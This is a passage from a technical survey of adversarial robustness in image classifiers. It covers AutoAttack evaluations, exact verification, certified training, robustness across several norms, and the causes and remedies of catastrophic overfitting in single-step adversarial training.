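The remaining two attacks are FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. It follows gradients of the scores, so the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy doesn't stop it. Square Attack uses no gradients, only the network's output scores, and tries up to 5,000 random changes per image.

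### How far the scores fell

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 published models that had no random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The exception was Qin and colleagues' model, whose published figure came from a version of PGD with 180 restarts and was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's.

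Most models trained with multi-step PGD or TRADES lost little accuracy. The TRADES model lost about 3 points, and an adversarially trained ImageNet model by Engstrom and colleagues fell from 33.4% to 27.6%. The table shows the separate attacks on six models. The first three were trained with PGD, and all except the second are CIFAR-10 models with a budget of about 8/255.

| Model | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
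|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Rice and colleagues | 58.0% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 61.4% | 53.4% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
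| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Each of the four attacks fails badly on at least one of these models. APGD on cross-entropy barely lowered the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' network, but the targeted version defeated that network completely. FAB fooled Xiao and colleagues' network on none of the images the network had classified correctly, while random search cut its accuracy to 20.4%.

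Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than changing the step size. Over the 43 models that Croce and Hein tested in the L-infinity norm, the best fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.8%. Adaptive steps lowered this to 54.0%, and switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it to 48.5%. Much of that drop came from defences with masked gradients, so the average overstates how much the new loss strengthens the attack on PGD-trained networks.

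Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test, not the ultimate attack. In 2026, Bunzel still calls it widely accepted, although researchers sometimes shorten it. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and tests on a quarter of the images, which gives scores about half a point above those on RobustBench.

### Is PGD close to the best first-order attack?

Results on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network support their conjecture that no attack using only gradients does much better than PGD. The strongest gradient attack in AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 44.3%, half a point lower than APGD on cross-entropy did. For Rice and colleagues' network, the difference was 3.6 points. But Wang and Zhang's network had 69.6% accuracy against APGD on cross-entropy, and its accuracy was 40 points lower when the same algorithm maximised a different loss.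 The conjecture is therefore roughly right for networks trained on PGD but unreliable for defences in general.

The conjecture can reasonably be read as a claim about the height of the maxima of one loss, in which case results with DLR, a different loss, do not contradict it. But under that reading the practical conclusion no longer follows, because an attacker can choose any loss.

On all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, was the strongest of the four attacks or tied for strongest. It left Mądry and colleagues' network 2 points less accurate than either version of APGD did. Mądry and colleagues had expected attackers without gradients to be weaker than attackers with them, but random search can find errors that even the best gradient attack misses.

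### Exact answers for small networks

AutoAttack may also miss errors, and only a proof can settle how many. The exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues works as follows for a ReLU unit that can switch on or off within the box. Let the unit's input x lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, and let y be its output. The solver introduces a variable a that is 0 or 1 and requires

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge x, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le x - l(1-a)$$

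If a = 0, the constraints force y = 0, and if a = 1, they force y = x. The difficulty depends mainly on how many units can switch, because each one doubles the number of combinations in the worst case.

Training has a large effect on how many units can switch. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 units. In the PGD-trained network, an average of 546 units per image could switch, and the solver needed 136 seconds per image. In a network trained to have a low provable bound on its loss, only 121 could switch, and the solver needed 3.5 seconds. For the PGD-trained network with a budget of 0.1, PGD found an error rate of 4.10% and the solver found 4.21%. The solver ran out of time on some images, so the true rate could be as high as 7.21%.

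On the easier network type, the solver gave complete answers for four budgets, with a separate network trained for each. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, counting only images the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Budget | Clean error | Error under PGD | True worst-case error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 11% |
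| 0.2 | 4.2% | 9.5% | 10.7% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.4% | 22.7% | 25.8% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.1% | 39.2% | 49.0% | 43% |

PGD missed a larger share as the budget grew. None of these networks was trained on PGD examples, so the shares may not apply to networks that were.

Newer verifiers cannot fill this gap. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* applies a leading verifier to seven-layer PGD-trained networks. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and verified none of the first ten, even on MNIST with a budget of 0.1, where the network kept 99.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network may well be robust on nearly all the MNIST images, but current verifiers cannot prove it in a reasonable time.

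Networks trained for verification can be used to check AutoAttack, because the share of images proven robust is often close to the share that withstands the attack. In the same paper, these shares are 94.0% and 94.6% for an MNIST network at 0.3, and 35.8% and 36.7% for a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, so AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of these two networks by less than 1 point. For a CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it could overestimate robustness by up to 3.3 points.

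### Training on an upper bound

Certified training produces networks with such proofs. It replaces PGD's lower bound on the inner maximum with an upper bound. If the upper bound is low, the true worst-case loss is also low, so training cannot achieve a low loss just by making an attack fail.

The usual way to get an upper bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a whole box of inputs through the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) gives the rule for each layer. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns a box with centre c and half-width r into one with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r. A ReLU then acts separately on the lower and upper ends of its interval. In the earlier logistic regression example, the centre has a score of 0.8 and the score's half-width is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the score lies between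 −0.1 and 1.7. This range is exact, and its lower end is the score that FGSM reached.

The bounds become loose with more layers, because IBP ignores how the units' values depend on each other. Suppose an input lies between 0.2 and 0.8, two hidden units both copy it, and the output is the first unit minus the second plus 0.5. The true output is always 0.5. IBP treats the units as independent, so the first could be 0.2 while the second is 0.8, and its range for the output runs from −0.1 to 1.1. If a positive output means the correct label, no perturbation can fool this network, but IBP cannot certify it. Training on the IBP bound favours networks whose intervals stay narrow, and these tend to be less accurate. Training on tighter bounds gives worse results than training on IBP's, possibly because they make the loss harder to optimise.

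Several of the best recent methods bring PGD back into training. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the PGD loss and the IBP loss. SABR runs PGD, then passes only a small box around the resulting point through the network. AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trains a network to match the outputs of a PGD-trained one on perturbed images while keeping the IBP loss low. These losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a verifier must provide the guarantee after training.

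The table shows some of the best results. "Retuned" marks figures from Kaulen and colleagues, who searched automatically for good training settings. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP, retuned | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 82.0% | 64.1% |
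| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP, retuned | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.8% | 30.7% |

These figures are probably too high for new data, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned settings on the test set, as is common in the field. When they tuned on held-out CIFAR-10 training images instead, the results were almost always worse. They also conclude that progress at 8/255 has stalled. The table supports this, since AD-CERT's certified accuracy is less than half a percentage point higher than that of plain IBP, a method from 2018.

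SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), does better at this budget because its architecture limits how much the scores can change. If no input value changes by more than ε, no score changes by more than ε. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to stay correct when the correct class's score leads every other score by more than 2ε.

Certified training can still lower accuracy considerably. The PGD-trained network from which AD-CERT learned had the same architecture and reached 73.6% clean accuracy and 42.0% under AutoAttack, while the certified network reached 53.7% and 36.7%. The certified network's advantage is that no attack within the perturbation budget can take its accuracy below 35.8%. For most uses, that guarantee does not seem worth the lost accuracy at 8/255, though the tradeoff is much better on MNIST, where certified training lowers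 clean accuracy by less than 1 point.

### Just beyond the training budget

All the tests so far kept perturbations within the training budget. Just above that budget, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network drops sharply, probably because of the thresholds in its first layer. If a threshold is at 0.4, as in the earlier example, an attacker with a budget of 0.45 can push every black pixel past it at once. Most of an MNIST image is black, so most of the image loses its protection at nearly the same budget.

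In the second layer, only the filters that use these thresholded images matter. The network also relies heavily on fixed biases for or against particular digits, perhaps because some digits are easier to attack and the network learns to predict them less readily.

Thresholds also make the network harder to test. A pixel below the threshold has a gradient of zero, even if a permitted change would take it above the threshold. PGD therefore has no gradient to follow for that pixel, whereas random search can still change it. This may be why Square Attack does so well on MNIST.

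The same problem affects a surprising early result. The network kept good accuracy under PGD even with an L2 limit of 4.5, where Mądry and colleagues thought the perturbations could confuse people. That limit is large enough to turn 20 black pixels completely white, and a threshold doesn't protect against such a change. In a later version of the paper, they added an attack that uses no gradients and found that PGD had greatly overestimated the network's L2 robustness. The network was weak to L2 changes because of the choice of box, but this was missed at first because PGD failed to find the perturbations that would have revealed it.

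### Other norms

The L-infinity box and an L2 ball allow very different changes. A common L2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker change one colour value by half the pixel range, about 16 times the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. If all 3,072 values change equally, each can move by only 0.009. The largest L2 ball that fits inside the box has a radius of 0.031, so even a model that resisted every attack in the box would have no guarantee against larger L2 changes. An L1 limit of 12, which caps the sum of all changes, lets an attacker switch 12 colour values from one extreme to the other.

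A linear example shows why training against attacks in one norm can make a model more vulnerable to attacks in another. Suppose classifier A uses a single input with weight 1, and classifier B uses 100 other inputs with weight 0.05 each. Both give an image a score of 0.25 for the correct class. An L-infinity attack with a limit of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so only A still classifies the image correctly. An L1 attack with a limit of 2 puts the whole change into the input with the largest weight. This lowers A's score by 2 and B's by 0.1, so only B is still correct.

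Even with an exact maximiser, L-infinity training would select A, the weaker of the two classifiers against L1 attacks. Averaging the classifiers doesn't help, because A must have at least 62.5% of the weight for the average to resist the L-infinity attack, but at most 12.5% for it to resist the L1 attack.

Athalye and colleagues also warned that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited robustness under other measures of distance. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, tests ten RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 under L2 and L1 limits as well as L-infinity, to find failures that testing under one norm would miss. Its L-infinity budgets go up to 0.3, almost ten times the training budget. A perturbation that large can seriously damage a photograph, so an error at that size is weak evidence against the model.

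### Rotations and shifts

A small rotation, like the one-pixel shift mentioned earlier, can take an image outside the box without changing its meaning. Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2017 that such rotations and shifts fool classifiers that are accurate on the original images.

They also found that gradient attacks do not reliably find the worst rotation or shift. The loss goes up and down many times as an image turns, and gradient steps stop at the nearest peak. PGD is therefore a poor maximiser for this set of changes, even though the set has only three dimensions (one angle and two distances) and the CIFAR-10 box has 3,072. With only three dimensions, an attacker can try a grid of combinations instead.

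### Training against several norms at once

A defender can allow L-infinity, L2 and L1 perturbations together and train on the worst of them. The simplest method runs a separate PGD attack for each norm and keeps the perturbation with the highest loss, which takes three times the computation of a single attack. Maini and colleagues combined the three attacks into one. At every step, their algorithm computes one gradient, derives a candidate step for each norm, and keeps the candidate with the highest loss, so the norm can change from step to step.

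A network trained on a combination of attacks kept 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could choose a perturbation within an L-infinity limit of 0.03, an L2 limit of 0.5 or an L1 limit of 12. Earlier ways of combining attacks had reached 40.6%. Both figures predate AutoAttack, so a modern test would probably lower them.

Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that, in a simple statistical model, increasing robustness to one type of perturbation must reduce robustness to another, much as in the example of classifiers A and B. In their experiments, no network trained on several attacks was as robust to each attack as a network trained on that attack alone. On MNIST, training on all three norms gave an unexpectedly low accuracy of about 50%, which they traced to gradient masking. A better maximiser could remove the masking but not the trade-off they proved.

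## Close inspection of single-step runs that collapse

Most early experiments with single-step training tested only the finished network. Wong and colleagues also measured accuracy under PGD during training and found that an FGSM-trained network can become fairly robust before it fails. Its accuracy under PGD then falls to zero within an epoch or two, while its accuracy on FGSM examples rises. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

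### A sudden loss of robustness

Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and varied the starting point and step size of the single-step attack. The table shows how the models performed against 50-step PGD with ten restarts after 30 epochs of training.

| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
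| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Clean accuracy doesn't show the collapse, since it was about as high in the two collapsed networks as in the others. A five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images is enough to detect it. Wong and colleagues ran this check during training and stopped when robustness dropped. With plain FGSM, the resulting network had 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended early.

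Robust overfitting, the slow decline in robustness on test images described earlier, is a different problem from catastrophic overfitting, after which PGD attacks succeed on the training images too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that when a penalty prevented the sudden collapse in FGSM training, longer runs still lost a little robustness on test images.

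Catastrophic overfitting may explain why the earliest FGSM-trained networks were so weak against iterative attacks. Wong and colleagues repeated Tramèr and colleagues' random-step training on MNIST with ten random seeds. Robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs must have kept much of their robustness while others lost nearly all of it. But some early networks may never have been robust. The published results for Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet networks don't show how robust they were midway through training, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no sudden collapse on ImageNet at perturbation sizes of 2/255 or 4/255.

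### Gradients that stop agreeing

FGSM finds the worst point in the box if the input gradient is the same everywhere in it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured how similar the gradient at an image is to the gradient at a random point in the box around it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\right]$$

Each coordinate of η is uniform between −ε and ε. The gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear in the box and close to 0 if the gradients point in unrelated directions.

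In their FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the collapse came around epoch 23 of 30. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell with it. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then FGSM had been an excellent inner maximiser, with the average loss under PGD never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

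To find out how training makes the loss so uneven, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, and it also collapsed. One of the filters had become a version of the Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing a pixel with its neighbours and strongly amplifies fine noise. When they set this filter to zero, alignment returned from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse.

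The filter's output passes through a ReLU, so a patch of the image contributes to the gradient only if the output there is positive. On clean images the output was mostly negative, but a little random noise made it positive on nearly half of the patches. Suppose an image has 100 patches with equal weight, and the output is positive on 4 of them without noise and 49 with noise, including 2 that are positive in both cases. The cosine between the two gradients is then 2/√(4 × 49), or about 0.14. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) therefore interprets gradient alignment as a measure of how sensitive a model is to random noise.

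Andriushchenko and Flammarion also explain why FGSM training starts well. They prove that a very wide one-layer network with random initial weights has an alignment of at least 0.5, and their ResNet-18 started at 0.85. FGSM therefore produces useful adversarial examples until training changes the weights too much. However, they could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in the ResNet-18.

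Nor does low alignment always mean low robustness: the more robust of Durgule's two networks had the less consistent gradients.

### The Frank-Wolfe measurement

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, detected the same change through the length of a perturbation. The Frank-Wolfe attack is an alternative to PGD that needs no projection. At each step it computes the corner of the box that FGSM would choose from the current point, then moves part of the way towards it:

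$$\delta_{k+1} = (1-\gamma_k)\,\delta_k + \gamma_k\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y)\big)$$

The weight γ₀ is 1, so the first step reaches the FGSM corner. The attack stays there unless some gradient components later change sign, in which case it averages different corners and ends up closer to the clean image.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts call the ratio ‖δ‖₂/(ε√d) the distortion, where d is the number of coordinates. It is 1 when δ is at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. They prove that distortion is high exactly when the signs of the gradient change little along the attack's path. In a two-step attack with γ₁ = 1/2, every coordinate whose gradient changes sign returns to zero, and the others stay at ±ε. The distortion is therefore √0.9 ≈ 0.95 if 10% of the signs change, and √0.7 ≈ 0.84 if 30% change.

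In the FGSM run, distortion fell when robustness collapsed, but it stayed high throughout training with a ten-step Frank-Wolfe attack. With a two-step attack, more than 30% of the signs changed between steps on collapsed networks, compared with as few as 10% on more robust ones. The two-step attack revealed the collapse even though it fooled the network on only 16% of images.

This result supports the alignment diagnosis but isn't an independent explanation, because both measurements show how much the gradient's direction varies within the box. It also fits Wong and colleagues' finding that PGD perturbations on a collapsed network lay further inside the box than on a robust one. But networks with only ordinary training also have low distortion, so it isn't specific to collapse.

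### Budgets and random starts

A larger box leaves more room for the gradient to change, so the risk of collapse grows with the budget. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255. Adding a random start and using a step of 1.25ε extended this range to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

A random start also delays the collapse. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained for 200 epochs at 8/255. Plain FGSM training collapsed around epoch 30 and the version with a random start around epoch 180, while training with seven-step PGD didn't collapse. A 30-epoch run with a random start can therefore finish without collapsing simply because it is short.

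Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly ε, so a network might learn to resist only changes of that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD but moving each perturbation to a corner of the ε-box, where every pixel changes by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% with ordinary PGD training, so the network evidently did not need perturbations from inside the box.

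They propose that the random start helps by shortening the perturbation. With a random start and a step of size α, the average squared change per pixel is

$$-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}$$

For α = 1.25ε, the mean squared perturbation per pixel is 0.79ε², or a change of about 7/255 per pixel at a budget of 8/255. For α = 2ε it is ε², the same as for plain FGSM, and Wong and colleagues' run with that step size collapsed. The linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations, so a shorter step without any randomness should work as well. With early stopping, plain FGSM reached 45.4% robust accuracy with a step of 7/255 and 36.4% with the full step, compared with 45.6% for the random start.

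*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) adds that a random start helps a network recover once it has begun to collapse, because the attack still moves in a useful direction from some starting points. To test this, the researchers removed the random start and instead ran PGD training for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times and remained robust. The two explanations are compatible, and neither depends on randomness itself.

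ImageNet doesn't fit this pattern neatly. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM run with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while their plain FGSM run did not. They didn't repeat these runs with other seeds because of the computation required, so the reversal may be due to chance.

### Weights saved every 100 batches

An epoch contains hundreds of parameter updates, so measurements once per epoch miss most of the collapse. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026), Pan retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Pan also saved a running average of the weights, in which each new set has a coefficient of 0.0005. The model collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds.

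In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The network with averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

Finer measurements showed that the cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before the sharp drop in robustness. The drop itself took about 75 batches. Images on which the correct class had only a small lead over the other classes tended to become vulnerable first, and much of the order recurred in a second training run.

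A weak test attack can miss the collapse completely, which is another case of gradient masking. On one network, accuracy under three-step PGD with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, even though ten-step PGD defeated the same network.

Pan then asked whether the training loss had pushed the network into this state. For 12 pairs of saved weights, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w:

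$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At each point, Pan recomputed the FGSM perturbations and measured the training loss, which stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the paths to collapsed weights, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value, and the training loss was no lower at the end. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely change the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

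The 7.5% figure makes the loss look flatter than it was. Pan used strong label smoothing, with a target probability of about 0.6 for the correct class. With this target, even a perfect fit has a loss of about 1.5, while a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3. If Pan's measurements include the smoothing, as the definition of the training loss suggests, a change of 7.5% is roughly a sixth of the range between these two losses. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, recorded a sudden drop in the FGSM loss at the collapse. The training loss may therefore favour the collapsed state more than Pan's percentages suggest.

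### Resetting to the averaged weights

The averaged weights stayed robust while the current ones collapsed, so Pan proposes switching to them when a collapse occurs. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with the averaged ones and continues training. It allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart.

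The threshold lies between the largest dip in healthy runs, 6.5 points, and the smallest first dip in a collapse, 9.6 points. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack, while a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and led to a final accuracy of 7.9%.

For the main results, Pan added the resets to a more elaborate method than plain FGSM. That method uses a single-step attack with a random start and two penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, ending at about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets, all four stayed robust and averaged 50.45%. The best earlier single-step method in the comparison reached 50.10%, and PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49%.

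These scores are weaker evidence for the resets than they seem, because only one of the four runs triggered any. Another seed that had collapsed without the safeguard did not collapse with it, even though no reset took place, so chance differences between runs must have played a part. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet the method scored 27.15% and 20.47%, more than PGD training with averaging, but it needed no resets there, so the gains came from the underlying method. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The best direct evidence is a control in which Pan took the run that had needed rescuing and reset its weights at a fixed epoch. It finished at 49.99%, so a reset can rescue a run without the detector.

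The remedy fails for plain FGSM training. With resets, this training reached 38.3%, about the same as in the benchmark without them. When the number of resets was unlimited, the program made 68 in 100 epochs. Pan attributes the failure to drift in a consistent direction, which eventually shifts the average too. The penalties in the underlying method are supposed to remove this consistent part of the drift.

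This explanation fits poorly with the claim that nothing pushes the weights towards collapse, because Pan measured the flat paths on plain FGSM training. A slight but consistent push is hard to see in any one update, but over many updates it can outweigh random movement. After 2,000 random steps of length 1, the typical distance from the start is about 45, whereas a steady push of 0.05 per step adds up to 100. One would expect such a push if the network can lower its loss by weakening the attack, as in Tramèr and colleagues' degenerate minimum.

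The averaged weights may also have survived mainly because they change slowly. One hundred batches after a collapse, weights from after the collapse make up only 5% of the average. Averaging does not cancel drift that accumulates like a random walk, although Pan makes the stronger claim that it cancels unbiased drift. The squared distance of a random walk's average from the starting point still grows, at about a third of the rate for the walk itself. In benchmark runs that collapsed, the averaged weights later collapsed too in 4 of 11 cases on CIFAR-10 and all 9 usable cases on CIFAR-100.

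### Collapse as a learned trigger

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (April 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues argue that accuracy on FGSM examples can be so high because FGSM accidentally plants a backdoor trigger. In a deliberate backdoor attack, the attacker secretly adds a pattern, the trigger, to some training images so that the finished model gives a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. FGSM perturbations for the same class may also share a pattern, and the network can learn to recognise it through a pathway separate from the one that recognises the object. This explanation extends Kurakin and colleagues' idea of label leaking to the whole collapse.

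Zhao and colleagues penalised perturbations that resembled the average perturbation for their class. At a budget of 16/255, random-start FGSM training ended with 0.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD without the penalty and 34.0% with it. They take this to confirm that the class patterns exist. But as printed, the penalty depends on the network's weights only through the sign of the gradient, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it is unclear how the penalty affects training. Even if it works as intended, it could prevent the collapse by changing the gradients in some other way.

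Other measurements fit the account less well. Zhao and colleagues found that the perturbations for different classes were distinct at epoch 5, when the network was stable, but overlapped completely at epoch 20, after it had collapsed. If the perturbations carried strong class patterns, they should have been easy to sort by class after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues infer that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation. Perturbations within a class were also less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, although the network's predictions on them were more alike.

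Treatments for backdoors helped. When a network collapsed, Zhao and colleagues trained all its weights on clean images for one epoch and then resumed FGSM training. All three runs with a random start finished robust. But Zhao and colleagues warn that collapse tends to recur after such treatment, which again suggests that single-step training itself leads the network back to collapse.

They also found unusually large weights in collapsed networks, and they suspect that these weights form the separate pathway. Penalising them prevented the collapse, but an ordinary penalty on squared weights didn't. Pan's results suggest a more diffuse change. Restoring the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most raised a collapsed network's accuracy under PGD only from 4.3% to 13.3%, far below its earlier 40.9%.

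### Telling the explanations apart

Loss of alignment explains the widest range of observations, including why FGSM fails while PGD still succeeds, why larger budgets and longer steps are riskier, and why the attack directions diverge before robustness collapses. But it only describes the shape of the loss around an image and doesn't explain why training produces that shape. It is also an unreliable warning sign. In one of Pan's collapsed runs, the cosine stayed at 0.85 and PGD accuracy stayed high on held-out images, while 50-step PGD accuracy on the test set fell to 25.6%. Pan suggests that the network had memorised the held-out images, but it is unclear how it could have done so without training on them.

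Penalizing misaligned gradients partly tests whether misalignment causes the collapse. The penalty prevented collapse in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 experiments, even at 32/255, which is good evidence that misalignment matters. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments at 16/255, all three runs with this penalty collapsed, possibly because the training settings differed.

Weight drift explains why clean accuracy rises and why averaging the weights rescues a run. As the network's own FGSM perturbations become harmless, it is in effect training on clean images again. Pan's account doesn't explain why small perturbation budgets are safe, or why the weights drift in that direction in plain FGSM training.

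The trigger account is most useful when a network does better on FGSM examples than on clean images, as Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks did. Harmless perturbations would have left accuracy about the same, so these must have helped. But a network can collapse without such help, since Zhao and colleagues' collapsed network with a random start had 76.6% accuracy on FGSM examples and 80.8% on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet networks were also weak against iterative attacks when they were trained with a single-step attack that didn't use the true label.

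Adding one image's perturbation to another image would test the trigger account directly. A researcher could compute an FGSM perturbation for a picture of a cat on a collapsed network and add it to a picture of a truck. The network's prediction should shift towards "cat" if the perturbation contains a trigger for that label, and remain "truck" if the perturbation is harmless. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether anyone can extract the triggers and use them to cause a collapse deliberately.

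Knowing the order of events would help to separate the other explanations. Zhao and colleagues compared networks 15 epochs apart, but Pan's measurements show that the decisive changes take a few hundred batches. Measuring alignment, outlier weights and the effect of transplanted perturbations every 25 batches in the same run would show which changes first. Restoring only the outlier weights in a collapsed network would show whether they cause the loss of robustness or just accompany it.

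## Controlled comparisons of cost and robustness

If a single-step attack stayed accurate for a whole training run, adversarial training would need two forward-backward pairs per update instead of the eight or eleven that PGD usually takes. Remedies for collapse try to achieve this reduction by keeping the single gradient step but changing its starting point, its length, or the loss that the network minimises.

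### Different starting points for one step

Most of the cheaper attacks fit one formula. The attack begins at a perturbation δ₀ and takes one sign step from there:

$$\delta = \delta_0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_0, y)\big)$$

Plain FGSM sets δ₀ = 0 and α = ε. Wong and colleagues draw each coordinate of δ₀ uniformly between −ε and ε, set α to 1.25ε, and clip the result to the box.

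N-FGSM (de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) draws δ₀ from the wider range between −2ε and 2ε, sets α to ε, and clips only to the valid pixel range, so a pixel can change by up to 3ε. If the noise and the sign of the gradient are unrelated, the typical change is √(7/3)ε, or about 12/255 at a budget of 8/255, compared with about 7/255 for Wong and colleagues' attack. This counts against the theory that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues raise this objection in *SORA* (2026) and credit the variety of perturbation sizes instead. The objection isn't decisive, though, because much of the added length in N-FGSM is random noise, which does little to raise the loss.

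FGSM-PGI takes its starting points from earlier perturbations. The program stores the perturbation of every training image and continues from it in the next epoch e:

$$\delta_e = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\Big(\delta_{e-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_{e-1}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Over many epochs, this resembles a PGD attack with one step per epoch, except that the weights change between steps. The method saves time but needs memory to store a perturbation for every training image. This takes about 0.6 GB in total for CIFAR-10 and 4.9 GB for Tiny ImageNet, which has twice as many training images and four times as many pixels per image.

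In free adversarial training, the two updates that share a backward pass at x + δ are as follows, with τ as the learning rate:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta L, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

The number of repeats per batch, m, has to stay fairly small. Shafahi and colleagues found that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed for small m but dropped drastically for large m.

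### Different losses

GradAlign, the penalty that Andriushchenko and Flammarion used against collapse, makes their measure of gradient alignment part of the loss, with η again a random shift within the box:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big)$$

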